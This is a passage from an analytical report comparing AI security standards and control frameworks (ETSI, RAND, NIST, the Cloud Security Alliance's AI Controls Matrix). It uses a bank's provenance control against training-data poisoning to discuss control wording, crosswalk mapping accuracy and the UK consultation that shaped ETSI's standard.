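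The standard still gives little detail on ordinary security. It calls for developers and system operators to follow "secure software supply chain processes" without describing any, so a company that has none would need another document.

### RAND's baseline and repeated controls

RAND also wrote its own controls, but arranged them in two layers. *AI Security Guide and Risk Assessment Tool* (Hodgson, Schwindt and colleagues, 2026) sets out baseline controls for every system and further controls for each lifecycle stage. It also includes a tool that recommends controls based on the user's answers. For the design stage, RAND's *Baseline Security Controls* includes vetting data vendors and checking a model's outputs against trusted sources for signs of poisoning. The stage-specific table adds measures such as digital signatures on training datasets, and links each control to threats listed by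 OWASP and BIML, a machine learning security institute. RAND used a weighted sum of those threats to rank the controls by how much risk they might reduce, which helps a small team decide which to start with.

RAND's lifecycle table deliberately repeats controls across stages, and many controls also appear in both layers. RAND repeats them because a safeguard needs different treatment at each stage and because a gap at any stage can undermine the whole system. The repetition is also practical, since an engineer who reads only the deployment table will still find access control in it.

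But a control should be repeated only if the repetition gives the reader something new to do. Of the 25 controls in RAND's design-stage table, 14 repeat a baseline control under the same identifier and in nearly the same words. For example, D.CSM-1 is an instruction in both tables to monitor systems continuously for unauthorised access or anomalies involving sensitive data. The design-stage table adds the matching threats but no instruction specific to design. For access control, the bank could do better by writing a different instruction for each stage. At the design stage it would decide who may approve a new data source, during development it would let only the pipeline's account write to the training set, and in operation it would apply the login rule.

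Repetition also makes numbering harder. In the baseline table, HT.STAP-1 means training staff on facility security and incident reporting. In the stage-specific table, it means training staff to recognise social engineering, which the baseline table calls HT.STAP-2. An auditor who writes "HT.STAP-1: passed" could mean either. Giving each requirement one identifier, with a suffix for the stage, would avoid this.

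### One control in full

Suppose the bank also trains its chatbot on 60,000 public web pages about loans and savings. Anyone who can edit one of those pages before the bank copies it can put text into the training set.

ETSI provision 5.2.4-2 requires developers to document how they obtained public training data, where it came from and how the model uses it, because they will probably discover poisoned data only after training, if at all. Under provision 5.2.4-2.1, the documentation should include at least the source, such as the page's address, and the date and time of collection. A developer can then work out whether a reported attack reached its data.

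The more useful half is therefore optional. A developer could satisfy the "shall" by saying that it copied pages from consumer finance sites in March and used them to fine-tune the model. That wouldn't help much if a researcher announced that someone had tampered with a particular site for two days that month. So the bank should turn the recommendation into a requirement.

Along with the address and time, the bank should keep the copy itself, because the page can change minutes after the bank copies it. The bank should also keep the copy's cryptographic hash, a short fingerprint that changes if anyone alters the file. ETSI requires developers to publish hashes for model components that they make available to others, but doesn't require them for training data. The finished control might look like this, again with illustrative numbers.

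| Part | Wording |
|---|---|
| Risk | An attacker alters a public web page before the bank copies it for training. |
| Owner | Head of data engineering |
| Stage | Development, and every retraining during maintenance |
| Trigger | Each training run, and any credible report that someone has tampered with a public source |
| Requirement: records | For each public page in a training set, the bank shall keep a copy, its hash, its address, the date and time of collection, and a list of the model versions trained on it. The bank shall keep these until it has retired all those models. |
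| Requirement: pipeline | The training pipeline shall reject any page with an incomplete record. |
| Requirement: response | Within four hours of a report, the owner shall list every affected page and model version. |
| Evidence | The records, the pipeline's rejection log and the results of each drill |
| Records test | A script checks every page in the live model's training set. One incomplete record or mismatched hash is a fail. |
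| Pipeline test | A tester adds 20 pages with incomplete records to a copy of the set. The pipeline must reject all 20. |
| Response test | A tester gives the owner 50 addresses with dates, of which 30 match pages in the set. Within four hours the owner must return exactly those 30, with the right model versions. |

The records test covers every page because a sample could miss many pages that lack a complete record. If 3% of the 60,000 pages lacked one, that would be 1,800 pages, and a random sample of 100 would still include none of them about one time in twenty (0.97^100 ≈ 0.05). A script can check all 60,000 with little extra effort. The response test includes 20 addresses that don't match in order to catch an owner who returns the whole list.

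This control shortens the time between somebody else discovering a poisoning attack and the bank removing the bad pages. It doesn't prevent or detect poisoning, because the hash only reveals changes made after the bank copied a page, and a page poisoned before then will have a valid hash. In the terms of Article 15(5), the control helps the bank respond to and resolve an attack, so a framework that listed it simply as "covers data poisoning" would mislead its readers.

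It also does not cover the data that the model's supplier used before the bank bought the model. The bank can ask for equivalent records but may not get them. If it goes ahead with a poorly documented model, ETSI requires it to justify the decision in writing, assess the risk and add mitigating controls.

### The same risk as an overlay entry

NIST's list of possible additions to the predictive overlay includes SR-04, Provenance. In the catalogue, SR-04 requires an organisation to document, monitor and maintain valid provenance for the systems, components and data it specifies. NIST hasn't written the overlay entry yet, but one that followed its template could read as follows.

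| Field | Possible entry |
|---|---|
| Control | SR-04, Provenance |
| Selected in the moderate baseline | No |
| Lifecycle phases | Model training, model maintenance |
| Assumptions | The organisation already controls who can change its training data. |
| Parameter | The data to track: every item of training data from a public source |
| Change to the requirement | Add: "For each item, record the source address, the time of collection, a hash and every model version trained on it." |
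| Discussion | Organisations often discover poisoned public data only after training. Where a third party hosts the model, ask it for equivalent records and note any it can't supply. |
| Relevant attack | The taxonomy's identifier for data poisoning |

This is much shorter than the bank's version because the catalogue already states the basic duty and the organisation's existing procedures cover much of the rest. The important row is the one that changes the requirement. If its contents were moved to the Discussion, following the pattern of NIST's eleven entries, an organisation could pass by recording "public web pages, March".

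The template has no field for an owner, a trigger to act or a pass mark. Leaving out the owner makes sense because an overlay serves many organisations with different job titles. A pass mark would be more useful, and NIST could add one as a parameter with a suggested value, such as the number of hours allowed for tracing a reported attack. NIST also lists SI-10(05), which restricts inputs to trusted sources and approved formats, and pairing it with SR-04 would add some prevention.

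### Prescribing a method or an outcome

The bank's control prescribes a method in one part ("Keep a hash of each page") and an outcome in another ("list every affected model within four hours"). The owner can choose how to achieve the outcome.

A prescribed method is easy to check. RAND's baseline includes closed-circuit cameras and access logs for computing facilities, with records kept for 90 days. Two auditors would quickly reach the same verdict on that, and a small company would know what to buy. But the company would also pass if nobody ever watched the footage. Prescriptions also go out of date as attackers change their methods. ETSI's reference list suggests how quickly this can happen. Its December 2025 standard cites the 2023 edition of NIST's attack taxonomy, although the next edition was already out. The old citation does no harm because ETSI keeps its references out of the requirements.

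Controls worded as outcomes last longer. Provision 5.1.2-6 requires developers and system operators to grant an AI system only the permissions on other systems that it needs to function, and to assess the risk of each. It doesn't mention agents, yet it would apply unchanged if the bank let its chatbot transfer money. The weakness, as with Article 15(5), is that someone still has to decide how much is enough. If assessors read ETSI's provision on withstanding adversarial attacks literally, everyone fails, and otherwise each assessor sets their own standard.

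Controls worded as outcomes can also be too loose to exclude much. In *Controls*, the list for its Secure AI Framework, Google tells model creators to use technologies that "minimize, de-identify, or restrict" personal data in training or evaluating models. Google usefully specifies who can implement this control and which risk it addresses, but a company could claim to comply after deleting only customers' middle names.

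The choice between setting an outcome and prescribing measures depends mostly on whether anyone can measure the outcome. The bank can time how long it takes to trace a reported page, so it should set a time limit and let its engineers choose the database. It can't measure whether 60,000 pages are free of poison, because it doesn't know what every kind of poison looks like. For that control, it has to prescribe the measures it believes in and record why, so that a later editor can replace them when something better comes along.

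The reader's resources matter too. A large bank has specialists who can turn an outcome into controls, but a ten-person lender may not. ETSI addresses this by keeping many of its provisions broad and putting implementation examples in a separate guide, TR 104 128, with a further specification for assessing conformity. ETSI can then update the examples without revising the standard. Auditors in a hurry may treat the examples as requirements, but this arrangement still seems better than a standard full of product settings or one that leaves small companies to guess how to comply.

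### When the wording itself fails

Some wording defects change who a control covers. ETSI defines affected entities as individuals and technologies that are "not directly affected by AI systems" or by decisions based on their output. Provision 5.3.1-3 says that developers and system operators should support end-users and affected entities during and after a security incident. If an attacker gets the bank's chatbot to reveal the balance of a customer who has never used it, she isn't an end-user. Because the leak affects her directly, she isn't an affected entity either, although someone with no connection to the bank would be.

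ETSI presumably meant people whom a system affects even if they don't use it, and it adds later in the definition that they don't necessarily interact with the system. The wording "people and systems that an AI system affects, whether or not they use it" would fix the problem.

Provision 5.5.1-1, on sharing a model, has a similar flaw. It requires a developer that transfers or shares ownership of a model or its training data to involve data custodians and "securely dispose of these assets". Read literally, it would require a bank that shared ownership of a model with its subsidiary to destroy the model. The drafters probably meant leftover copies.

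Two cross-references also appear to be swapped. Provision 5.2.1-4 refers readers to clause 5.2.3 for securing data, and the next provision refers them to clause 5.2.2 for open-source components. But clause 5.2.3 covers the supply chain, and clause 5.2.2 covers infrastructure.

Qualifiers are harder to judge. Developers have to provide security patches "where possible", which is fair because nobody can patch every weakness in a model. The phrase alone would be a loophole, but the next provision requires contingency plans for systems that can't receive updates. NIST's guidance on least privilege has no such additional requirement. NIST asks organisations to "consider assigning" separate identities to their pipelines and services, so an organisation that considers the idea and rejects it has still followed the guidance.

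An easy way to find these problems is to ask someone to look for the least work that would satisfy a draft. Someone doing this with the bank's own control would notice the word "credible" in the trigger. A busy owner could dismiss an awkward report as not credible, and the four hours would never start. The bank should start the four hours when any report arrives, and let the owner judge its credibility within that time.

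## Mapping controls to several standards at once

The bank will have to explain its control for public training data to several parties. The authority that enforces the AI Act will ask what the bank does about data poisoning, an ISO auditor will ask how it documents its data, and a corporate customer may ask whether it follows ETSI's standard. A crosswalk, a table showing which items in one framework correspond to which items in another, lets the bank do the work once and look up which other requirements it counts toward.

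*AspisAI* (Tsafac Nkombong, Dag and colleagues, 2026) describes a prototype that checks evidence this way. In its example, a company submits an approved access policy and a report showing 95% coverage for multi-factor login. One rule checks both, and the result counts towards ISO/IEC 27001, NIST's Cybersecurity Framework and the UK's Cyber Essentials scheme. But if a link in the table is wrong, the company makes a false claim under every standard that relies on it.

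### Relations between two items

Many crosswalks pair items without stating how they are related. *Mapping Relationships Between Documentary Standards, Regulations, Frameworks, and Guidelines* (Scarfone, Souppaya and Fagan, 2024), which sets out NIST's mapping method, gives the example of an "Identity Governance" control paired with SP 800-53's control for account management. A reader can't tell whether the two are equivalent, one is part of the other, or they merely overlap. NIST's method therefore offers several sets of labels for relationships, including one from set theory for items of a similar kind.

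| Relation of A to B | Meaning | Does meeting A also meet B? |
|---|---|---|
| Equal | A and B have the same content. | Yes |
| Superset of | A contains everything in B and more. | Yes |
| Subset of | B contains everything in A and more. | Only in part |
| Intersects with | They overlap, but each has content that the other lacks. | Only in part |
| No relationship | They have nothing in common. | No |

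The mapper also has to state whether the comparison concerns the items' wording, their meaning or the result of carrying them out. Scarfone and colleagues compare two NIST requirements about managing identities, one for "devices, users, and processes" and the other for "individuals, processes, and devices". The two only intersect in wording, but they are equal in meaning if "users" and "individuals" refer to the same people.

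A second set of labels suits items of different kinds, such as a legal duty and a technical control. Item A supports item B if doing A helps achieve B, wholly or in part. The mapper can add that A is only one example of how to achieve B, that B is impossible without A, or that A must come first. Another label marks contradictions, and would apply if one standard required the bank to keep chat logs for a year and another required it to delete them after 90 days.

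Here is how the bank's control for public web pages might look in a crosswalk.

| Item | Relation of the bank's control to it | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| ETSI 5.2.4-2.1 (should): record the source and time of collection | Superset of | The bank also keeps the page, its hash and a list of models. |
| ETSI 5.2.4-2 (shall): document how the developer obtained public data, its source and its use in the model | Intersects with | The bank keeps hashes, which ETSI doesn't ask for, but doesn't describe how the model uses the data. |
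| SP 800-53 SR-04: provenance | Intersects with | SR-04 can also cover software and hardware, but sets no time limit for tracing a page. |
| AI Act, Article 15(5): resolve data poisoning | Supports (example of) | The records identify the pages to remove, but the bank could find them in other ways. |

In the second row, the bank's control goes beyond ETSI's recommendation but misses part of the requirement above it, so the bank needs to add a description of how the model uses the data. A table with only a tick in each row would not have shown this gap.

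One control can match several items in the same framework, as with the two ETSI provisions. *An Alignment Between the CRA's Essential Requirements and the ATT&CK®'s Mitigations* (2025), which compares the EU's Cyber Resilience Act with MITRE's catalogue of attack techniques, keeps its mapping simple by matching each mitigation to only one legal requirement. Under that rule, the bank would have to drop one of its ETSI rows, perhaps the one that revealed the fault.

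### Shared topics and chains of links

Mapping ten standards directly to each other takes 45 tables, one for each pair, and a new edition of any standard affects nine of them. OpenCRE, an open-source project from OWASP, instead links each standard to a shared list of topics, so ten standards need ten sets of links.

van der Veer, Gasteratos and Skoutaris (2023), in *OpenCRE.org*, show how this works for a cloud security control on protecting logs. OpenCRE links the control to a common requirement called "Log integrity", which contains narrower topics such as preventing anyone from injecting false entries and keeping clocks synchronised. For each topic, the user can open NIST's text, the related attack pattern, code samples and testing guides. OWASP (2024) also lists a Map Analysis feature, which traces connections between standards through the shared topics.

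A shared topic helps readers find relevant text, but it isn't evidence of compliance. One standard might link to "Log integrity" because it forbids staff from editing logs, and another because it requires accurate clocks, so a company could meet the first and fail the second.

The underlying problem is that overlap isn't transitive. If A overlaps with B and B overlaps with C, A and C may have nothing in common, whereas if A is a subset of B and B is a subset of C, then A is a subset of C. Scarfone and colleagues give a similar warning about chains of "supports" relationships.

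Kekatos, Ioannou and colleagues (2026), in *The Amplifier Effect*, show what can happen when software does not account for this. They examined two EU-funded compliance platforms for small companies, which they describe as their own. When a user answers a question, each platform copies the answer and its evidence to every question linked to that one, directly or through other questions. They estimate that one answer produces 1 + k(F − 1) claims, where F is the number of frameworks in use and k is the average number of links from a question to each other framework. With four frameworks and k = 3, the estimate is ten claims.

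In their example, the first question is whether a company's risk assessment covers known vulnerabilities. Three links later in the chain, the question is whether the company sells products without known exploitable vulnerabilities. A company that had found 40 vulnerabilities and fixed none could truthfully answer yes to the first question, and the software would record a yes to the last. Kekatos and colleagues inspected the platforms' design rather than observing users, so they don't know how often this happens. Requiring someone to approve each copied answer would catch many such errors, but would take up some of the time that copying saves.

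### The AI Controls Matrix

The Cloud Security Alliance has published crosswalks for its cloud catalogue for years, partly to reduce "compliance fatigue" (Chin, 2018, *Methodology for the Mapping of the Cloud Controls Matrix*). Its AI Controls Matrix includes that catalogue and adds controls for AI. The matrix now has 247 control objectives in 18 domains, up from 243 in the first version (Bregkou, 2026, *AI Controls Matrix v1.1*). Only one domain, Model Security, is not in the cloud catalogue. Its 13 controls cover topics such as model poisoning and the protection of model weights, though other domains also contain AI-specific controls.

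The Cloud Security Alliance's *AI Controls Matrix* (2025) is a spreadsheet that lists five attributes for each control objective: the type of control, its owner, the part of the architecture it concerns, the lifecycle stages it applies to and the threats it addresses. The owners fall into five roles. A model provider trains models, and an orchestrated service provider runs the platform that connects them to a company's systems. An application provider builds the product that people use, an AI customer uses somebody else's AI service, and a cloud service provider supplies the infrastructure. A bank that buys a model and builds a chatbot on it is both an AI customer and an application provider, and fine-tuning the model may make it a model provider too. The bank can filter the spreadsheet by role and lifecycle stage instead of reading all 247 rows.

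Version 1.1 comes with a questionnaire for assessing an organisation and with mappings to other frameworks. Bregkou summarises the mappings as follows.

| Framework compared with the matrix | No gap | Partial gap | Full gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| BSI AIC4, German criteria for AI cloud services | 210 (85%) | 34 (14%) | 3 (1%) |
| ISO/IEC 42001 | 145 (59%) | 97 (39%) | 5 (2%) |
| AIUC-1, a certificate for AI agents | 70 (28%) | 73 (30%) | 104 (42%) |
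| EU AI Act | 50 (20%) | 112 (45%) | 85 (34%) |
| NIST AI RMF and its generative AI profile | 18 (7%) | 119 (48%) | 110 (45%) |

Each row adds up to 247, so the rows count the matrix's objectives. "No gap" means that the other framework covers the whole objective, and "full gap" means that it covers none of it. According to the AI Act row, a company that complies with the Act would already meet 50 objectives, partly meet 112 and have to start the other 85 from scratch.

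The bank is more likely to want to implement the matrix and find out how much of the Act that satisfies, but the table can't show how much.

### Why coverage doesn't work in reverse

A small invented example proves the point. Suppose a catalogue has six controls and a law has four duties.

| Catalogue | Covered by the law? | Law | Covered by the catalogue? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Log every conversation | Yes, by A | A. Log every conversation | Yes, by 1 |
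| 2. Restrict who can change the training data | Yes, by B | B. Restrict who can change the training data and screen it for poisoned records | Partly, by 2 |
| 3. Encrypt the servers' disks | No | C. Let a person overrule the system | No |
| 4. Lock the server room | No | D. Register the system with the regulator | No |
| 5. Update staff laptops | No | | |
| 6. Test the backups | No | | |

The law fully covers two of the catalogue's six controls (33%), while the catalogue fully covers one of the law's four duties (25%). The percentages differ partly because the lists differ in length, but also because a matched control and duty may not cover each other equally. For example, duty B covers all of control 2, but control 2 covers only half of duty B.

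Neither percentage limits the other. If the publisher deleted controls 3 to 6, the law would cover 100% of the catalogue, but a company that implemented the whole catalogue would still fail duties B, C and D. If the legislature repealed those three duties instead, the same company would comply fully, although the law would then cover only one of the original six controls.

The AI Act row has the same limitation. All 50 objectives with no gap could correspond to a single broad duty. The row would also still show 50, 112 and 85 if the matrix had no counterpart to the conformity assessment that the Act requires for high-risk systems. To plan for Article 15(5), the bank needs a table that lists what the matrix has for each of the 25 combinations of attack and response.

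The Cloud Security Alliance has published mapping tables in both directions, and a table's name isn't enough to show which direction it takes. Its guidance for the ISO/IEC 27001 mapping describes gaps in the ISO standards relative to the cloud catalogue, and its *CSA CCM v4.0 Addendum* (2022) does the same for a Japanese government programme. Its mapping for DORA, the EU's law on digital resilience in finance, instead lists gaps in the catalogue relative to the law. The alliance's *AICM to AIUC-1 Mapping* states that its purpose is to help organisations with an AIUC-1 certificate meet the matrix.

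### What lies behind the counts

A full gap often reflects a choice of scope. AIUC-1 has 104 full gaps, but Bregkou explains that 97 of them concern subjects such as physical security and staff vetting, which AIUC-1 deliberately leaves to ISO 27001 and similar standards. Without those 97, the comparison covers 150 objectives, of which AIUC-1 fully covers 47%, partly covers 49% and misses 5%. The seven remaining gaps matter more to a security team, since the missing items include a specific control against prompt injection and tests of the response to AI incidents. Similarly, the NIST AI RMF leaves infrastructure security to SP 800-53, so its 110 full gaps don't mean that an organisation following NIST's advice would neglect physical security.

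The ISO/IEC 42001 row may understate the gaps. The Cloud Security Alliance's *AICM to ISO 42001 Mapping*, released for public comment in 2025, compared the matrix with ISO/IEC 42001 "complemented by" ISO 27001 and 27002, two general information security standards. The final row lists only ISO/IEC 42001, but its count probably also reflects coverage by the other two, because five full gaps is surprisingly few for an AI management standard when so much of the matrix concerns ordinary infrastructure. A company certified only against ISO/IEC 42001 should expect more work than the row suggests.

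The number of partial gaps is the least informative total, because an objective that lacks one date counts the same as one that lacks nearly everything. The AI Act has 112 partial gaps. The Alliance's detailed mappings usually include notes on what is missing and what to add, so the bank should read those notes before estimating any work from the totals.

Bregkou also gives each framework up to five stars for alignment. ISO/IEC 42001 and AIUC-1 both get four, although ISO/IEC 42001 fully covers 59% of the matrix and AIUC-1 only 28%. Bregkou justifies AIUC-1's rating by its strong coverage of AI-specific domains. That may be fair, but the stars then reflect a judgement about similarity of purpose, and they would mislead a bank that used them to estimate its remaining work.

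Even a perfect table that starts from the law's requirements would not settle whether a control complies with the law. Dhiman argues that crosswalks between ISO/IEC 42001, the NIST framework and the AI Act hide differences in legal status, subject and how they define risk, which no mapping can remove. The authority enforcing the Act can still reject a control that the bank's ISO auditor has accepted.

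### How accurate mappings are

All these counts depend on people or software judging each pair correctly, and few publishers report how often they do.

Tsafac Nkombong and colleagues compared seven of AspisAI's mappings with NIST's own reference mappings, and four matched exactly. The other three pointed to a different control in the same family, which they don't count as errors. That seems generous, because controls in the same family can do different jobs. In SP 800-53, for example, account management and least privilege belong to the same family, but a company can do the first well while giving everyone far too much access. Seven is also a very small sample. Even if it were random, the true rate of exact matches could be anywhere from about 25% to 84%. A simple keyword-matching program did much worse at recovering AspisAI's curated mappings, with an F1 score of about 0.30. F1 combines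 the share of proposed links that are correct with the share of correct links found, and a perfect score is 1.

Schroeder (2026), in *Argument-Aware Semantic Alignment of Normative Texts*, ran a larger test on expert mappings between security rules for the North American electricity grid and NIST's Cybersecurity Framework. A language model rewrote each requirement as an argument, with a claim, the facts behind it and the reason those facts support it. A classifier then compared the arguments as well as the original text. On NIST requirements it hadn't seen in training, the classifier's average F1 score was 0.79, against 0.74 without the arguments. The most useful feature was the similarity between the two requirements' reasons, which makes sense because controls with similar wording can have different purposes.

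Half of the test's 396 pairs were true matches, which made it easier than real mapping. Comparing the matrix with a standard of 100 items would involve 24,700 pairs, nearly all of them unrelated. If software wrongly accepted only 5% of those, someone would have to find and remove about 1,200 false links. The false pairs in the test were pairs that the experts hadn't listed, so the classifier may have lost marks for finding links that the experts missed. Schroeder's language model dates from 2024, and current models may do better.

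Voicu (2026), in *Validating LLM-Generated Control Mappings Beyond Aggregate Accuracy*, tested a language model on the AI Controls Matrix itself. The model sorted 20 of its controls by their function in FAIR-CAM, a risk model that separates controls that prevent, detect or respond to losses from those that correct weaknesses in other controls or support decisions. Voicu measured agreement with Cohen's kappa, which removes the agreement that chance alone would produce:

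κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) ÷ (1 − chance agreement)

Two raters who put most controls in the same category will often agree by chance. If they agree on 85% of controls and would agree on 75% by chance, kappa is only (0.85 − 0.75) ÷ 0.25 = 0.4.

| Test | Result |
|---|---|
| Agreement with one human expert | Kappa 0.85 |
| Valid categories | No violations of 82 rules |
| Agreement with a route through published crosswalks | 7 of 11 controls, kappa 0.46 |
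| Telling apart similar descriptions of controls with different functions | 3 of 8 pairs |
| Same label after rewording | 79% |

The fourth result shows why reviewers shouldn't be satisfied with the first two, though most would be. The paired controls used nearly the same words, but one called for assessing a threat and the other for resisting it. A model that confuses them could report that the bank blocks poisoned data when the bank only studies the risk. The disagreement with published crosswalks is harder to interpret, because the mapping through those crosswalks relied on a third framework and could itself be wrong. The test used only 20 controls and one expert, so it is more useful as a method than as an estimate of how well models map controls.

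People also disagree about mappings, though the evidence is limited. *UGAF-ITS* (2026), which merges obligations from ISO/IEC 42001, the AI Act and the NIST framework for transport systems, relied on its own team's coding without an independent check. The team plans to have two practitioners code 30 obligations. The closest available figures come from a different task in *A Deterministic and Auditable AI Security Risk Assessment Framework* (2026), where assessors scored evidence for AI security controls from 0 to 3. They gave exactly the same score 60% of the time and were within one point 97% of the time. Some disagreements arose when a project's documents described a security scan but nothing showed that the project enforced it. Mappers face much the same choice between "no gap" and "partial gap", so a second person could easily disagree with many of the labels in a crosswalk made by one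 person.

### Checking a mapping

Suppose the bank wants to know how much of Article 15(5) it would meet by implementing the matrix. It could check its mapping as follows.

1. Write down the question, the direction and the exact versions. AIUC-1's row, for example, refers to the edition for the second quarter of 2026, and the NIST row will need new work if NIST finalises its draft successor to the AI RMF.
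2. Start with a sample. Voicu suggests 20 to 30 controls that include the rare categories as well as the common ones. Problems with the labels will show up here, while they are still cheap to fix.
3. Have two people map the sample separately and calculate kappa. In the Alliance's DORA spreadsheet, the second reviewer comments on the first reviewer's results, which can catch mistakes but doesn't measure how often two people would independently agree. If kappa is low, the bank should rewrite the definitions of its labels before it goes on.
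4. Record a reason for every relation. For a partial match, the reason should name the missing part, so that an engineer can add it and a later reviewer can challenge it. Scarfone and colleagues also recommend telling a standard's publisher about any unclear wording that the mapping reveals.
5. Map in both directions. Starting from the 25 combinations in Article 15(5) reveals duties with no matching objective, which are the bank's legal gaps. Starting from the 247 objectives reveals links that the first pass missed, along with work that the clause doesn't require. Lethaby, in *Framework Mappings and Coverage Analysis for 21 Compliance Frameworks*, offers mappings in both directions between SP 800-53 and other frameworks, so the extra work is feasible even on a large scale.
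6. If a language model drafts the mapping, test it on pairs of controls with similar words and different functions. A person should read both texts for any link that the model or a tool has inferred through a third framework.
7. When either document changes, compare the old and new texts and repeat the mapping for every changed item. The bank should keep the old table too, because an auditor may ask what it relied on at the time.

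## Drafting with practitioners and the public

A crosswalk carries over every fault in the documents it connects. Publishers try to catch those faults earlier through community drafting, in which people outside the publishing body help write the framework. Supporters argue that practitioners improve the text because they know which controls work, and that the result represents more people, though the evidence for the first claim is stronger.

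### Who decides what goes in

| Method | Example | Who can contribute | Who decides |
|---|---|---|---|
| Formal consultation | UK call for views on AI security | Anyone, until the deadline | Government officials |
| Volunteer working group with peer review | Cloud Security Alliance's AI Controls Matrix | Volunteers write, outsiders review the draft | The group and the alliance's staff |
| Live channel with the drafters | NIST's Slack channel for its overlays | Anyone who joins | NIST staff |
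| Open repository | OWASP AI Exchange | Anyone can propose an edit | The project's leaders |
| Standards committee | prEN 18282 | Experts from national bodies and approved outside organisations | National standards bodies, by vote |

In every row of the table, more people can propose text than can approve it. The OWASP AI Exchange, for example, lets anyone suggest a change through GitHub, but people have to apply to join its authors, who talk in a closed Slack channel. In JTC 21, the European committee on AI standards, the standards bodies of about 25 countries make the decisions (Hallensleben, 2025), and the European Commission gives feedback along the way.

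The methods also differ in how much the two sides can talk. Suppose the bank wants NIST to require separate identities for training pipelines, which the overlay outline only suggests. In the Slack channel, the bank's engineers can propose this to the NIST staff who write the overlays, and the staff can ask how the bank does it now and what it costs. NIST also holds workshops, where it can test ideas with practitioners before writing them down. A written consultation rarely allows such exchanges, so an official who doesn't understand a comment may drop it.

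But a formal consultation usually leaves a better record than a Slack channel. The UK government published an answer to each question it asked, and anyone can compare those answers with the changes it made. NIST has no similar duty to explain what it did with a Slack message. A chat also favours people whose employers let them follow it during the working week. It is probably best to use a live channel for early ideas and a formal comment period for the full draft.

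### The UK call for views

ETSI EN 304 223 started as a draft code from the UK's Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT). DSIT's *A call for views on the cyber security of AI* set out 12 principles, based on guidelines the National Cyber Security Centre published in November 2023. DSIT invited comments from 15 May to 9 August 2024 and planned workshops with industry bodies during those 12 weeks.

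DSIT received 123 responses, 68% of them from organisations, according to its *Government response on AI cyber security* (2025). Of the 116 respondents who answered the question about DSIT's overall plan, 80% agreed and 11% disagreed. Support for including each principle ranged from 83% to 90%.

These percentages are weak evidence of whether people liked the wording. The question about the plan asked for a single answer covering a voluntary code, a global standard based on it and the choice of ETSI to develop that standard. The questions about the principles asked whether each one belonged in the code. For Principle 1, on staff awareness, about 96 people said yes, and 58 of them also commented. They most often asked for new provisions.

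DSIT also counted each response once, whether it came from one person or a trade association with hundreds of members. techUK (2024), which represents UK technology companies, reported that most members who contributed to its response saw no need for a new national code. They wanted the government to encourage companies to apply existing standards to AI, and only then look for gaps. They also complained that using this code alongside a separate one for software vendors would take significant effort.

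DSIT's case for a new document had some support from a survey of 350 businesses that had adopted AI or were considering it, in which 47% had no security practices specifically for AI. But those businesses may have been ignoring the existing standards too, so the survey doesn't show that a new document was the way to close the gap. DSIT's stronger argument was that standards bodies had so far paid little attention to baseline security for AI. Other respondents had the opposite objection and wanted the government to make the requirements mandatory straight away.

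The response is weakest on the level of detail. Of 107 people, 45% said the draft gave enough detail to improve security, 32% said it didn't and 23% didn't know. DSIT calls the 45% "a majority" and gives this support as a reason for not adding sub-provisions. It is a majority, of about 58%, only if the people who didn't know are left out. Even among those who said the detail was sufficient, the most common theme in the comments was a need for more.

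DSIT also didn't want the code to be prescriptive, which would have been reason enough by itself. It commissioned Kainos, a technology company, to write the implementation guide, which was a sensible answer to people who wanted examples. The decision was also less strict than it sounds, since the same response lists several new sub-provisions, including one on helping employees report security risks.

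The consultation was much less useful for estimating costs. Of the 65 organisations that answered the question, 62% expected the code to affect them financially or in other ways. DSIT asked those organisations for data but got very little.

### What changed after the comments

DSIT's two documents make it possible to compare the wording before and after.

| Subject | Draft, May 2024 | Revised code, January 2025 |
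|---|---|---|
| End of life | No principle | New Principle 13, on transferring or retiring models and data |
| Hashes | Developers should record hashes or signatures in a model's documentation | Developers shall release hashes so that others can verify components |
| Recovery | System operators shall be able to restore a known good state | They should be able to |
| Red teaming | Evaluations should include red teaming or other adversarial testing | General security testing, preferably by independent testers |
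| Guidance for end-users | Developers should explain how to use the system securely | The guidance is a "shall" |
| Staff training material | Organisations shall review it at least every six months | No fixed interval |

DSIT reports four changes from "should" to "shall" and only one in the other direction, although companies might be expected to use a consultation to weaken the rules that will apply to them. The new rule on hashes is also stronger in substance, because a bank that wants to check whether the model it downloaded is the one the developer released can't use a hash kept in the developer's private file.

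The one reported downgrade matters, though, because returning to an earlier model is one of the few dependable responses to poisoning. The bank required its staff to do it within four hours. Under the revised code, a bank with a recovery plan could meet every requirement on the subject even if it couldn't restore a working model. DSIT says the change reflects feedback but doesn't explain what the feedback was.

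Red teaming, in which testers act as attackers, was recommended but never required. Some respondents found the testing provisions too prescriptive and pointed out that no agreed international framework for red teaming existed. The lack of a framework would be a good reason not to require a particular method, but it is a weaker reason to drop a recommendation that left the method open. An attack by a skilled tester is also some of the best evidence a bank can get about its chatbot's security.

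DSIT's view of the code's scope mattered more than how many respondents asked for a change, which is a reasonable way to run a consultation. Requests for an end-of-life principle and for ethics provisions were both in its "less commonly cited" category, for themes that fewer than 15% of respondents mentioned. DSIT accepted the end-of-life principle, partly because other international bodies include retirement in the AI lifecycle, but rejected the ethics provisions because ethics was outside the code's scope.

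Some respondents clearly improved the text by raising problems that people inside one department could easily miss. The draft used "data controller" for anyone who controls data permissions, although the term already has a specific meaning in data protection law. Many respondents objected, and DSIT changed it to "data custodian". The draft also required developers to tell end-users about new model functions and let them opt out. Respondents said this would be hard for open-source models, and DSIT rewrote the provision to cover updates instead.

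### Errors that entered after the consultation

DSIT had intended to send the code to ETSI in September 2024, within eight weeks of the deadline for comments. It did not publish the revised version until 31 January 2025, and then took it to ETSI. It chose ETSI because industry has a key role there, the standards are free and the process is usually fast. Some respondents had asked DSIT to work through other standards bodies, but the consultation gave respondents less influence over that choice than over the code's wording.

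Two of the faults in ETSI's standard are in material that DSIT added after the public had commented. Respondents had said that the draft overlooked people who are affected by AI but don't use it. DSIT added a category of "affected entities" in response, but its definition leaves out anyone directly affected, and ETSI kept that definition unchanged. The second fault is in the end-of-life principle, which was also new. Read literally, one of its provisions would have a developer dispose of a model it has just shared.

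DSIT tested the revised code with what it calls close stakeholders in industry and government, and ETSI's members then worked on it, but none of them fixed the definition. A public comment period limited to the new and changed passages might have caught the flaw, since the people who had raised the problem would have had a reason to check the solution. Perhaps three weeks would have been enough, because nobody would have had to reread the rest.

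DSIT's account also leaves out at least one important change. The 2024 draft said system operators "should" log the inputs and outputs of their AI systems, while ETSI's standard says they "shall" log what users and the system do. DSIT describes its change to this provision as a slight amendment to clear up confusion about "inputs and outputs", so a company that relied on its account could miss a new requirement. Publishing a marked-up copy of the draft would have avoided this.

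### How OWASP's text reached the standards committees

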